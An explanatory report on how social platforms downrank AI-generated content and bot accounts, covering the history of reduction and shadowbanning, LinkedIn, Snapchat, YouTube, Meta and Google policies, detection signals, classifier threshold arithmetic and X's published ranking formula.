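# Downranking as a control on AI-generated content and bot accounts

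## What is downranking, and how does it differ from removing content?

Downranking means showing an item or account to fewer people on social media or another online platform without deleting it. A downranked post stays up and anyone with the link can open it, but the platform's feed shows it less often or to a narrower audience. Platforms have long handled spam and clickbait this way. From 2018 the largest ones openly extended the practice to misinformation and to posts that came close to breaking their rules, and since 2025 they have increasingly applied it to AI-generated material and bot accounts.

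Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video produced wholly or mainly by a generative AI model. AI slop is the everyday name for low-effort synthetic content made in bulk, though platforms define it differently. A bot persona is an account that software runs and that presents itself as a person. An autonomous agent is an AI system that decides on and carries out its own actions online, such as posting and replying, with little human input. These categories only partly overlap. For example, a carefully made AI film is synthetic content, but few people would call it slop, and an agent that openly says it is a machine is not a bot persona.

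### From the stock to the screen

A platform holds millions or billions of items and a phone shows one or two at a time, so the software behind a feed narrows the choice in stages, starting by gathering candidates. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes YouTube's system as picking out a few hundred videos, chiefly because they resemble what the viewer has already watched or are currently popular. X, formerly Twitter, draws candidates for its "For You" feed from accounts the user follows and from a machine-learning search of posts by other accounts, according to the description published with its code (X, 2026).

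Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, answer, share or watch each candidate, and the system combines these predictions into a single score. Some predictions lower the score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that the ranking code Twitter published in 2023 gave a large negative weight to the chance that a user would respond with something like "not interested". Filters drop whatever the user should not get, such as posts from people they have blocked. The system then puts the rest in order, and the user seldom gets far past the top of the list.

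Downranking can happen at any of these points, with different effects. If the platform leaves an item out of the candidates, users won't see it however far they scroll. If it keeps the item as a candidate but lowers its score, the item is still ranked against the others, and Gillespie notes that a penalised video may even rank high for a viewer whose history matches it closely enough. The platform can also apply either measure only to certain users, based on age, region or past behaviour.

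Similar score penalties can have different effects. Suppose a user looks at the top 20 of 500 candidate posts. A penalty that moves one post from 3rd place to 15th has little effect, while a similar penalty that moves another from 15th to 60th means the user won't see it.

### The range of sanctions

Downranking is one of several things a platform can do to an unwelcome item, and platforms often do more than one at once:

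- Demotion lowers an item's ranking score, so that it competes less well for places in the feed. Under an earlier version of the policy in Meta's *False news*, Facebook left false stories up and showed them lower down.
- Recommendation exclusion bars an item from the feeds of people who do not follow its author. Reddit's "quarantine" does this to whole forums: subscribers still get the posts, but nobody else meets them on the front page or in search results.
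- Filtering hides an item from some users and not others. In 2021 Instagram introduced a setting with three levels for "sensitive" posts in its recommendations, and made the middle level the default.
- Labelling attaches a notice, such as a fact-checker's verdict, and on its own leaves reach alone.
- Demonetisation cuts off payments. A YouTube video may go on playing as before and earn its maker nothing.
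- Removal deletes the item or closes the account. Lyons (2018), in *The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed*, a post by a Facebook product manager, gives hate speech, fake accounts and terrorist content as examples.

The two main forms of downranking are demotion and exclusion from recommendations. Filtering is also downranking when the platform imposes it, but is more like a service when the user chooses it. Instagram's default setting falls between the two.

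Facebook said that by July 2021 it had removed over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million others. Removals therefore made up about a tenth of the pieces it acted on.

### The turn to reducing

*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019) dates Facebook's strategy of that name to 2016, and Gillespie finds passing mentions of downranking as early as 2015. The company began to defend the practice in public in 2018. In May, Lyons explained that Facebook would remove content that broke its rules and use ranking to reduce content such as clickbait and sensationalism, which broke no rules but which users said they disliked. In July, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, confirmed to an interviewer that the company moved some offensive posts down the feed but would remove such posts in Myanmar, in an exchange reproduced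 by Nieman Lab (2018).

Zuckerberg made his fullest argument that November, in a note that VWS (2020), the Dutch health ministry, later released with its correspondence. He wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to the line of what a platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. Moving the line would therefore only move where engagement rises. If the platform instead cut distribution more steeply as a post neared the line, provocative posts would lose their advantage and people would make fewer of them. Zuckerberg attributed the pattern to Facebook's own research but gave no data. Gillespie remarks that the note's two graphs look mathematical but are not, and he is unconvinced by the theory of human taste behind them.

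YouTube followed in January 2019, announcing that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people harmfully, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat earth. It said the change would affect less than one percent of videos, all of which would stay available to subscribers and in search. In a later guide to its recommendations, YouTube reported that US watch time on such videos from recommendations to non-subscribers fell by 70% in 2019. Outsiders can hardly check this figure because YouTube's own systems classify the videos.

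Facebook's published reasons for demoting material instead of changing the rule and deleting it were the incentive problem, its users' dislike of the material, and the idea that a platform owes more care over what it recommends than over what people have chosen to follow. Platform staff privately told Gillespie that demotion also provokes fewer accusations of censorship. Gillespie adds that platforms keep earning money from users who seek the material out. Demotion also lets a company act before it can explain what is wrong with something. The private testimony comes from background conversations with a dozen or more unnamed employees of five platforms, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

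Gillespie argues more broadly that recommendation and content moderation are one activity, though companies assign them to different teams and critics study them separately. Moderation teams filter out the worst material, recommendation teams select the most appealing, and reduction uses recommendation tools for moderation. YouTube's announcement supports this view, since the same post introduced the policy on harmful misinformation and described a fix for viewers tired of endless cookie videos.

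Facebook's published list of what it demotes covered near-violations, misinformation, and junk (clickbait, "engagement bait", and unoriginal or recycled posts). AI slop fits in the junk category. Zuckerberg's theory that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules is not very relevant to slop, since a bland synthetic picture is nowhere near breaking them. Slop is a nuisance mostly because there is so much of it.

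Platforms have not moved steadily towards more reduction. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was making too many mistakes and censoring too much. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Fact-checkers' verdicts had been one of the triggers for demotion.

### How "shadowban" changed its meaning

Shadowbanning is older than any of these policies. In a 2018 history of the term, Vice found a similar practice in the shared text-based worlds of the early internet, where users called it "toading". On later bulletin boards and forums, a shadowban meant that a moderator made a user invisible to everyone else while the user's own screen looked normal. The only clue was that nobody replied. The Conversation dates the word "shadowban" to 2001.

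In July 2018, after a news report that some senior Republicans did not appear in Twitter's automatic search suggestions, President Trump accused the company of shadowbanning them. Twitter denied this and, as ITPro's *Twitter: 'We do not shadow ban'* reported, defined shadowbanning as making someone's posts "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it" without that person's knowledge. The denial could be true under that definition. It was much harder to sustain under the broader definition in Greenberg (2018), *Shadow banning*, a fact-check published on the day of Trump's post, which included any practice that limits someone's reach. Two years later, Twitter announced that tweets it had labelled as COVID-19 misinformation would be less visible to people who did not follow the author.

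Platforms could deny shadowbanning while describing the same practice in their policies under another name. Gillespie (2022) makes this point in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning* and warns critics that using "shadowbanning" loosely makes it easy for companies to evade criticism. He prefers "reduction" for that reason. Researchers have mostly settled on a middle meaning of "shadowbanning". Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, define it as limiting the visibility of some users without their knowledge, and note that Twitter sometimes attributed such restrictions to "bugs".

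A shadowban reduces a user's reach without notice, and the lack of notice sets it apart from other downranking. If a platform demotes a post and tells its author, there is no shadowban, though the author loses just as many readers. X moved some way towards giving notice in August 2026, when it began testing a tool that shows users the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's statement, which refers to visibility and reach. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*, a report for the technology site Engadget, still used the older word "shadowbanned" in the headline.

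### Why AI-generated material makes the choice harder

Reduction policies developed around posts that people made one at a time. A generative model can produce a song, a video or a thousand replies for almost no money, so anyone who has an item removed can replace it immediately. Two hypothetical cases show how this changes the incentives. Someone who spends $50 on a video and expects to earn $80 from it will stop if the platform halves its reach, because the video now loses $10. Someone who spends ten cents on a synthetic video and expects to earn $5 makes a profit until the platform has cut its reach by 98%. Deletion has the same weakness, since catching half the uploads before anyone sees them also only halves the expected return.

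Much of this material also breaks no rules. An AI-generated kitten or three hours of synthetic piano music is neither hateful nor fraudulent, and several platforms supply the tools to make them. Removing such material would mean banning a method of production, including the good work made with it. Under the distinction Lyons drew in 2018, most slop belongs in the "reduce" category.

Bot personas can be removed as fake accounts, which Facebook has long treated as grounds for removal. Zuckerberg wrote that it had removed more than 1.5 billion fake accounts in two quarters. An autonomous agent that openly identifies itself as one isn't deceptive in this way, so a platform that finds a thousand of them tiresome needs another reason to act, or a different sanction.

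Detection is also uncertain. A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category such as AI slop, and it can give a careful human writer's work a high score. Human reviewers make mistakes too. In 2018 Facebook's reviewers handled over two million pieces of content a day and, for some types of content, made the wrong call more than one time in ten. An error rate of one in ten across all content would have meant 200,000 errors a day. Those reviewers were applying written rules to things they could see, such as nudity, whereas a paragraph of text may carry no visible sign of whether a person or a model wrote it.

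Downranking looks attractive for controlling AI-generated content and bot accounts because its mistakes do less harm. If a platform wrongly closes a person's account, they lose everything on it, but if it wrongly demotes their posts, they lose some readers and can get them back. The milder penalty also tempts platforms to act on weaker evidence, and the people affected are less likely to notice. A deleted video is visibly missing, but a demoted post looks like any other unsuccessful post.

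Whether downranking works depends on which of three results is intended. The first is that people see less synthetic content or fewer bots in their feeds. The second is less spread, meaning a shorter cascade, the chain of views and reshares that starts from one post. An early cut in views can compound because the people who see an item today help determine who sees it tomorrow, but not if the item is travelling by private message or on another site. The third is that the makers post less or give up.

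Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. YouTube's 70% figure covers only views that came through one route. It doesn't measure whether anyone uploaded fewer such videos, which is what Zuckerberg's argument predicted for Facebook. The effects can even offset each other. If a platform halves the views of every synthetic video and the makers respond by uploading twice as many, users see as much slop as before.

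## Which AI content and accounts do platforms downrank?

In 2026 LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, and Snapchat, the messaging and video app, both adopted rules against AI slop. LinkedIn's rule targets generic posts, while Snapchat's targets videos made entirely by a model. For example, a manager who has a chatbot tidy up her account of a failed product launch should keep her reach on LinkedIn, because the story is hers and contains something specific. Snapchat wouldn't recommend a short film of the same story to strangers, however good it was, if she made it with another company's video generator.

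Other platforms check for copying, suspicious posting behaviour or a missing AI label, and many of their rules don't affect reach. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content. The paper sorts their measures into six types, including labelling, limits on payment and the extension of existing rules to AI material. Reduced reach is not one of the six, though it could fall under "AI-specific restrictions". The LinkedIn and Snapchat rules came after June 2025.

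| Platform | What it tests for | What happens | Is this downranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn posts (May 2026) | Generic content | The post mostly stays within the author's network | Yes, recommendation exclusion |
| LinkedIn comments (2026) | Posting behaviour and generic wording | LinkedIn blocks many automated attempts | Mostly blocking |
| Snapchat Spotlight (July 2026) | AI origin, except for Snapchat's own tools | Strangers don't get the video as a recommendation | Yes, recommendation exclusion |
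| Facebook (by 2026) | Unoriginal content | Lower priority; repeat offenders may lose recommendations and pay | Yes, with demonetisation |
| YouTube (reworded July 2026) | Generic or copied content; AI "experts" | The channel loses its payments | No, demonetisation |
| Pinterest (October 2025), TikTok (November 2025) | AI origin | Users can ask for less of it | Only for users who choose it |
| Google Search (March 2024) | Mass publishing to manipulate rankings | The site ranks lower or disappears from results | Yes, or removal from results |

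### Generic content

LinkedIn limits the reach of posts it flags as generic but does not delete them. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, these posts often won't be shown beyond the author's first-degree contacts. Laura Lorenzetti, LinkedIn's executive editor, announced the rule in a post that PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* dates to 20 May. To train its models to recognize generic posts, LinkedIn had editors label thousands of posts as generic or original, typically with several people judging each one.

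It's less clear whether the rule also covers dull posts that people write themselves. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* quotes Lorenzetti describing the target as material that "appears to be generated by AI and lacks clear perspective". Read literally, this excludes platitudes that a person writes without AI. On 30 July, LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, described a broader target. He announced classifiers for posts that are "AI-slop or generally low-quality content", according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn’s Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now*, and said they would reduce such posts in suggestions and in content from outside a user's network.

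In practice the test relies partly on signs of AI authorship. The Next Web reported that LinkedIn gave the "it's not X, it's Y" construction as an example of what it wants to demote. People wrote sentences like that long before chatbots did, so LinkedIn will presumably demote some human-written posts too. It has not published a false positive rate.

Downranking posts solely because they were AI-generated would affect far more of LinkedIn. Pangram, which makes a tool for detecting AI text, flagged 40% of the network's long posts and 30% of its short ones as fully AI-generated, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Even if those figures are somewhat too high, LinkedIn would be downranking a large share of its posts. It would also have penalised members for using its own "Enhance your post" tool, which rewrote posts with AI. LinkedIn withdrew that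 tool on 30 July, the same day it added a button for reporting posts that seem like slop, and replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice.

YouTube also tests for generic content, but its stated penalty is to withhold pay from channels whose videos look templated or feel repetitive when watched in a row. It judges the channel as a whole, so a creator can lose the income from all their videos because of a batch of generic ones. Creators can still be paid for videos made with AI, for example if they use it to visualise a character and story they invented. YouTube does not pay for AI personas that pose as experts, such as an AI "doctor" giving diagnoses. It doesn't mention any loss of reach in these rules, so a channel could in principle lose its pay and still be recommended.

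YouTube has renamed the rule twice, from "repetitious" to "inauthentic" content in July 2025 and then to "generic or repetitive" content in July 2026. It described both changes as clarifications, but the 2025 definition also covered content that is "easily replicable at scale", and the current one omits that phrase. The omission seems sensible, because a cheap video generator makes nearly everything easy to replicate at scale. The current definition depends more on whether viewers would find the videos repetitive.

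YouTube has closed some channels too. Net Influencer reported a count by Kapwing, a video-editing company, according to which YouTube had removed 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels. Together they had about 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. The count is often reported as 16 terminations, but 11 channels had gone completely and the other five were still open with no videos left. Kapwing was counting from outside, so it's hard to tell whether YouTube or the owners emptied those five. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) also cites Kapwing and gives a total of at least 18 channels deleted or hidden. The disappearances began in late 2025 and sped up in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*

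YouTube probably downranks some slop as well. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in his January 2026 letter that YouTube would reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on its systems for combating spam and clickbait (quoted in Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*). However, the detailed criteria in YouTube's monetisation policies cover who gets paid rather than how videos are ranked.

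### AI origin

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced on 31 July 2026 that "wholly AI-generated videos" were ineligible for recommendation in Spotlight, the app's public feed of short videos (*Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*). The rule applied from that month. Users can still upload these videos and their followers can still see them (The Next Web, *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*). The rule depends almost entirely on whether AI made the video, like the one the music service Deezer applies to fully AI-generated tracks.

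Snap makes an exception for its own AI tools, but has published two versions of it. Its announcement keeps videos eligible if someone has "enhanced or edited" them with Snapchat's AI tools, which suggests that a person filmed something first. Snap's *Content Guidelines for Recommendation Eligibility* (2024), which the company has since updated, has a broader exception that covers AI-generated content created within Snapchat. Under this version, a clip generated from a prompt inside the app can appear in Spotlight, while an identical clip from another company's generator can't. The difference matters in practice because Snap's Animate It, launched in December 2025, makes AI videos from open-ended prompts.

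The guidelines are also ambiguous about the penalty. They list outside AI content as ineligible for recommendation, but then say that the ranking algorithm "rewards" human-made content over it. If the algorithm only gives human-made videos a higher score, Spotlight would still recommend some outside AI videos, which a strict exclusion would prevent.

Snap's tools mark their output, but transparency can't be the whole reason for the exception, because the guidelines exclude outside videos even when their makers disclose the AI. Snap also has a commercial interest in the exception. PPC Land lists the AI products Snap has launched for users and advertisers since 2025, including AI Clips, a feature that came with payouts for developers. PPC Land also notes that Snap's announcement doesn't define the boundary between enhancement and generation. A video of stock footage with a synthetic voiceover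 could count as either.

Pinterest and TikTok let users decide how much AI-generated content they see. In October 2025 Pinterest introduced controls for categories such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor. TikTok announced a similar control the next month, within its existing settings for choosing how much of each topic to see. Both companies treat AI origin as a matter of taste. AI-generated content keeps its full audience among users who never open the settings, which I expect is most people on any platform.

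### Unoriginal content, and the demotions Meta dropped

Facebook's main test is whether a post is original. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*, a post is original if the publisher filmed or created it, or added something substantial to existing material, such as commentary or new information. Meta gives lower priority to straight copies, slightly altered clips, basic reaction videos and compilations, which it counts as unoriginal. Accounts that keep posting mostly unoriginal material may also lose recommendations and payments.

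This test catches a good deal of human work and could miss a lot of AI slop. Someone who stitches together other people's football clips by hand fails it, while a newly generated video of a kitten rescuing a fireman would seem to pass, because nobody has posted it before. Allowing such videos suits Meta's other plans. In July 2026 it launched an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a video generator, Muse Video. Zuckerberg told investors that month that the two tools would "dramatically expand the universe of content" people can discover on Meta's services, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

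Meta has also been dropping demotions. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, its public list of what it demotes, records these removals among others:

- In October 2023 Meta removed the guideline on content close to breaking its rules, the category at the centre of Zuckerberg's 2018 argument for reduction. It explained that it now took a "personalized ranking approach" to such posts.
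- The same month it removed the guideline on Pages that post unoriginal videos, which it had added less than two years earlier, and stated that it no longer reduced their distribution.
- In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines at once, including those on Pages it predicted to be spam, unoriginal news articles, inauthentic sharing and repeat violators of its policies.

A deleted guideline doesn't always mean the demotion has stopped. Meta gave a reason for only one of the fourteen removals in 2025, and in earlier years it sometimes deleted an entry because another rule already covered the problem. It had also resumed penalising unoriginal videos by 2026. The log is also unreliable on timing. In October 2024 Meta disclosed that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022 and that the log had omitted the change, so for about two years the list wrongly showed that Facebook was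 demoting fake accounts.

### Posting behaviour

Platforms can also focus more on how an account posts than on what it posts. LinkedIn does this with comments, which users have an incentive to automate because comments can bring their author visibility and the ranking system treats a post with many comments as popular. People used automated commenting tools even though LinkedIn's terms banned them, so its classifiers check the volume and pattern of comments as well as their wording. Someone using a tool may comment much faster and more often than they could by hand. Srinivasan said the company was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day, which is a stronger measure than downranking because no one sees the comments.

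Since March 2024, Google's spam policies for web search have covered sites that publish large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. An offending site may rank lower or not appear in the results. Google therefore doesn't need to prove that AI wrote the pages, though it still has to judge their purpose.

Google researchers have also described a system that finds groups of video channels sharing the same template and closes the whole group. Fstoppers reports that, according to their paper, the system terminated 130,000 channels in six months, but cautions that Google has not confirmed that YouTube runs it. Checking groups of channels suits mass-produced content better than checking single videos, because no single video has to look suspicious. It also puts legitimate media companies at some risk, since their channels share templates and upload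 schedules too.

### Missing labels

Few of these rules depend on whether the maker disclosed the use of AI. Snapchat excludes outside AI videos with or without a label. YouTube says its AI labels do not affect whether a video can earn money, according to PPC Land. Since May 2026, YouTube has added more of these labels automatically by reading provenance data, meaning metadata or watermarks that record how a file was made.

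Governments have shown more interest in disclosure than in downranking. When Gao and colleagues wrote, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all types of AI-generated content. Transparency duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Platforms could help enforce such rules by downranking unlabeled AI-generated content.

Both ways of linking labels to reach have a drawback. If a platform downranks everything with an AI label, creators can avoid losing viewers by not disclosing their AI use. Snap's rule partly has this problem, because a creator who discloses gains nothing and makes the video easier to identify. If the platform downranks only unlabelled AI material, creators have a reason to be honest, but the platform must find that material without their help. This is feasible for a video that still has a watermark but much harder for text.

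### What the press calls a crackdown

News coverage often groups these measures together. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists steps by eight platforms as "restrictions on AI-generated content", but only Snapchat's clearly has the platform itself cutting reach. Pinterest's is a user setting, YouTube's and X's limit payments, TikTok's are labels and user education, and Reddit's is tougher spam enforcement. Instagram's concern whether people may use AI to remix other users' pictures. The LinkedIn entry mentions the reporting button but leaves out the rule that lowers reach.

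News reports on a single rule tend to make it sound stricter than it is. TechRadar's *LinkedIn is finally set to crack down on AI slop* said readers would no longer see AI-generated content in their recommendations, but LinkedIn still recommends AI-assisted posts that it considers original. The headline of TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) describes a tightening, but the article reports YouTube's position that it was clarifying existing policy.

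Tubefilter's *Snapchat won't let creators monetize fully AI-generated videos* (2026) reported that creators could no longer submit these videos to Spotlight or earn money from them there. Snap's announcement does not restrict uploads or payments. The claim about money is partly right in practice, because Snap's payouts depend on views and videos that aren't recommended get views much more slowly.

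## How does a platform turn a suspicion into less reach?

A rule against generic posts or fully synthetic videos has no effect until software can identify the items it covers. Platforms first collect signals about an item, such as a watermark or a burst of user reports, and a model turns the signals into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the platform applies a penalty, and sometimes someone reviews the decision later. X has given the clearest public view of the penalty step by publishing much of its ranking code in 2026. The evidence on the accuracy of the earlier steps is mostly one ambiguous number from LinkedIn.

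### The signals

Provenance data is the strongest signal when a file has it, because a generator's watermark leaves little doubt about where an image came from. OpenAI uses both a watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's history, for its images, and ByteDance has added watermarks to its video model Seedance 2.0, according to The Next Web. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a file wasn't AI-generated, because a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata and not every generator adds a mark. A mark also doesn't indicate quality, since a generator puts the same one on everything it makes.

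EU law should make marked files more common. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June, gave older systems the extra four months. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, this was its only extension to Article 50.

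The mark can be a watermark or metadata, and providers of AI systems must add it. People and firms that use the systems professionally must separately disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Neither duty applies to a platform merely because it hosts the content, so a platform can still choose whether to look for the marks and what to do when it finds one. The law will probably help least with text, because a paragraph copied from a chatbot and pasted into LinkedIn carries no metadata.

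For text, platforms rely mainly on classifiers. LinkedIn trains its classifier on posts that editors have labelled and, according to Entrepreneur, on patterns in how members engage with posts. A classifier like this catches formulaic writing. It is likely to miss AI text that someone has edited or filled with specific detail, and it will flag some human writing that uses clichés. Pangram's scores, which many news reports on slop rely on, are estimates based on style and don't prove who wrote something. PYMNTS adds that independent researchers have found some AI text that detectors misclassify as human. Substack, the newsletter platform, offers readers a Pangram scan only for texts of more than 100 words, which rules out many comments and replies.

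Signals based on posting behaviour don't depend on how the text reads, so they should remain useful as models write better. For example, X puts a "fast reply spam" label on replies that appear within seconds of a stranger's post, and the label lasts 30 days, as Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026. Software that waits a few minutes would avoid the label. The label can also catch people who reply quickly, and X has since exempted people who are answering someone who replied to them.

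User reports catch slop that annoys people, whether or not it carries a mark. More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). That is a lot of data, but it comes from fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered members. Reports miss anything that fools or pleases its readers. LinkedIn trains its classifiers on every report, and because the reports are suspicions, the classifiers may partly learn what members think AI writing looks like.

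Finally, a platform can use an account's record. Meta has described a stricter demotion, for a set period, for people, Pages and groups that have broken its rules on several recent occasions. It also applies to people who open extra accounts to get around the rules. A platform can use records to identify persistent offenders, but not new accounts, which have no history. The reliability of a record also depends on whether the earlier enforcement decisions were correct.

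### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically produces a number, such as an estimated probability that a post is slop, and the platform decides how high that number must be before it acts. A lower threshold catches more slop but also flags more ordinary posts. Outsiders need both error rates to judge this trade-off, and LinkedIn has given at most one of them, saying that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time.

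The 94% figure most naturally means that the system caught 94 of every 100 generic posts. It could also mean that 94 of every 100 flagged posts were generic, or that the system was right about 94% of all posts. The last result might not be impressive, because if only 5% of posts were generic, a system that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

Suppose the first reading is correct, and assume that the system also wrongly flags 6% of other posts. LinkedIn has published no such figure, so the 6% is purely an assumption. Here is what would happen to one million posts:

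| Share of posts that are slop | Slop correctly flagged | Other posts wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 376,000 of 400,000 | 36,000 of 600,000 | About 9% |
| 5% | 47,000 of 50,000 | 57,000 of 950,000 | About 55% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but the second row has much less slop to find, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones. In both rows, it wrongly flags about one in seventeen of the posts people write themselves.

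Both rows are fairly realistic. Pangram put the AI-generated share of LinkedIn's long posts at about 40%, but it flagged only 4.4% of the Reddit material it scanned, most of which was replies, as wholly or partly AI-written. Not all AI-generated posts are slop, so the slop rate on LinkedIn is presumably below 40%. The share of slop can also change over time. If downranking cut it from 40% of posts to 5%, the share of an unadjusted classifier's flags that were wrong would rise from one in eleven to more than half.

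One way a platform can reduce wrong flags is to raise the threshold for flagging a post. Suppose 5% of a million posts are slop, and the stricter setting catches only 80% of the slop but wrongly flags 1% of other posts. Wrong flags then fall from 55% of all flags to about 19%, but the platform misses 10,000 slop posts instead of 3,000.

It can also wait for several flags before it acts against an account. According to Mick, X does something like this with adult posts, labeling the whole account if three of its latest five posts get flagged. If the same rule were applied to slop, with the 94% and 6% rates from above, it would catch 99.8% of accounts that post only slop and about 0.2% of accounts that post none. If 5% of accounts post slop, only around 4% of the accounts caught would be innocent. But this calculation favors the rule by treating each mistake as independent. Someone whose natural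 style resembles a chatbot's will probably get flagged repeatedly, so the rule offers them little protection.

X also runs some spam checks only on posts by people the viewer does not follow. These include "high recall" classifiers, which catch as much spam as possible but produce more false positives. Following the author removes 26 checks, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August 2026 code. This seems reasonable for readers to the extent that they lose less when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden than when a friend's is. The author may lose a lot, though, because new readers come from people who do not yet follow them.

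### The ranking formula

Once a platform has decided to penalise a post, the penalty has to enter the system that ranks the feed. To score a post, X's system takes the predicted probability of each action by the viewer, such as a like or a report, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

X first published this version of its code in January 2026 without the weights, and added them on 13 August. Social Media Today listed the main ones, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. The unwelcome actions have much larger weights, such as −234 for a report. Here is an example with five of the actions and invented probabilities:

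| Action | Weight, August 2026 | Assumed probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | +0.100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | +0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.14** |

If the model predicts a 0.5% chance that a viewer will press "not interested", rather than 0.2%, the score falls to about 0.01. So a post that people find tiresome can lose most of its reach without any AI detector.

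*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports or likes the post already has. After the August release, people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter at all. Because the formula doesn't count reports, a mass-reporting campaign doesn't subtract a fixed amount per report, though it could still affect the post through the model's training or separate moderation systems.

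The predictions are personal, so the formula alone does not push slop down for everyone. If a viewer enjoys AI-generated kittens, the next one will get a high score. To show that viewer fewer of them too, a platform has to add a penalty that overrides the prediction.

### How the penalty enters

The gentlest method is to multiply a post's score by a fraction. X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so the post in the example would drop from 0.14 to about 0.105. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author within a short period. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts approach a floor of 25%. Neither multiplier is specific to AI, but the repeat-author cut most affects anyone who posts in bulk from a single account.

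Multiplying a post's score by a fraction lowers it only if the score is positive. A score of −0.20 multiplied by 0.75 rises to −0.15, so the penalty would help the post. X avoids this by first compressing all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps the worst posts at the bottom and in the same order.

A platform can also leave out part of the sum. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking. In the example above, that would remove 0.10 and leave a score of 0.04. Mick thinks the rule is in effect but could not confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code.

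Setting the score to zero is harsher. According to *Demoted, but not labelled*, Onyx Digital Intelligence's independent reading of the August code, X does this to replies that its systems classify as coordinated spam, and normally attaches a label as well. The labels have fields for an expiry date and for limiting the effect to certain countries or viewers, though the public code doesn't show how often X uses these fields.

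A filter removes a post without changing its score. X's visibility rules run after ranking and can allow a post, put it behind a warning or remove it from the feed. The system picks 50 posts to show 35, so it can replace the ones it drops. LinkedIn's rule for generic posts has a similar effect for people outside the author's network, although LinkedIn has not published the code behind it.

### What the published code leaves out

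X's release is unusually detailed and shows quite well what a label does to a post, but it omits the parts that would show which posts get the label. X left out its instructions to the language models that classify spam "to reduce gameability", according to a code comment reported in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. *What's missing*, an unsigned inventory of the August release, reports that X also hid several severity cut-offs by replacing them with 9.99.

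X has not released its full ranking model either. An X executive said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves (Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*), but the model X released is a demonstration version, smaller than the one in production. X also has not published the training data, which researchers asked for in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). That article also listed the missing weights as a problem, which the August release has resolved.

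The trained model matters more than the code around it. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of X's algorithm had preferences anyone could read in the source code, whereas the current system learns its preferences from what gets a reaction. If the model favoured or disfavoured AI-written posts, the formula would not show it.

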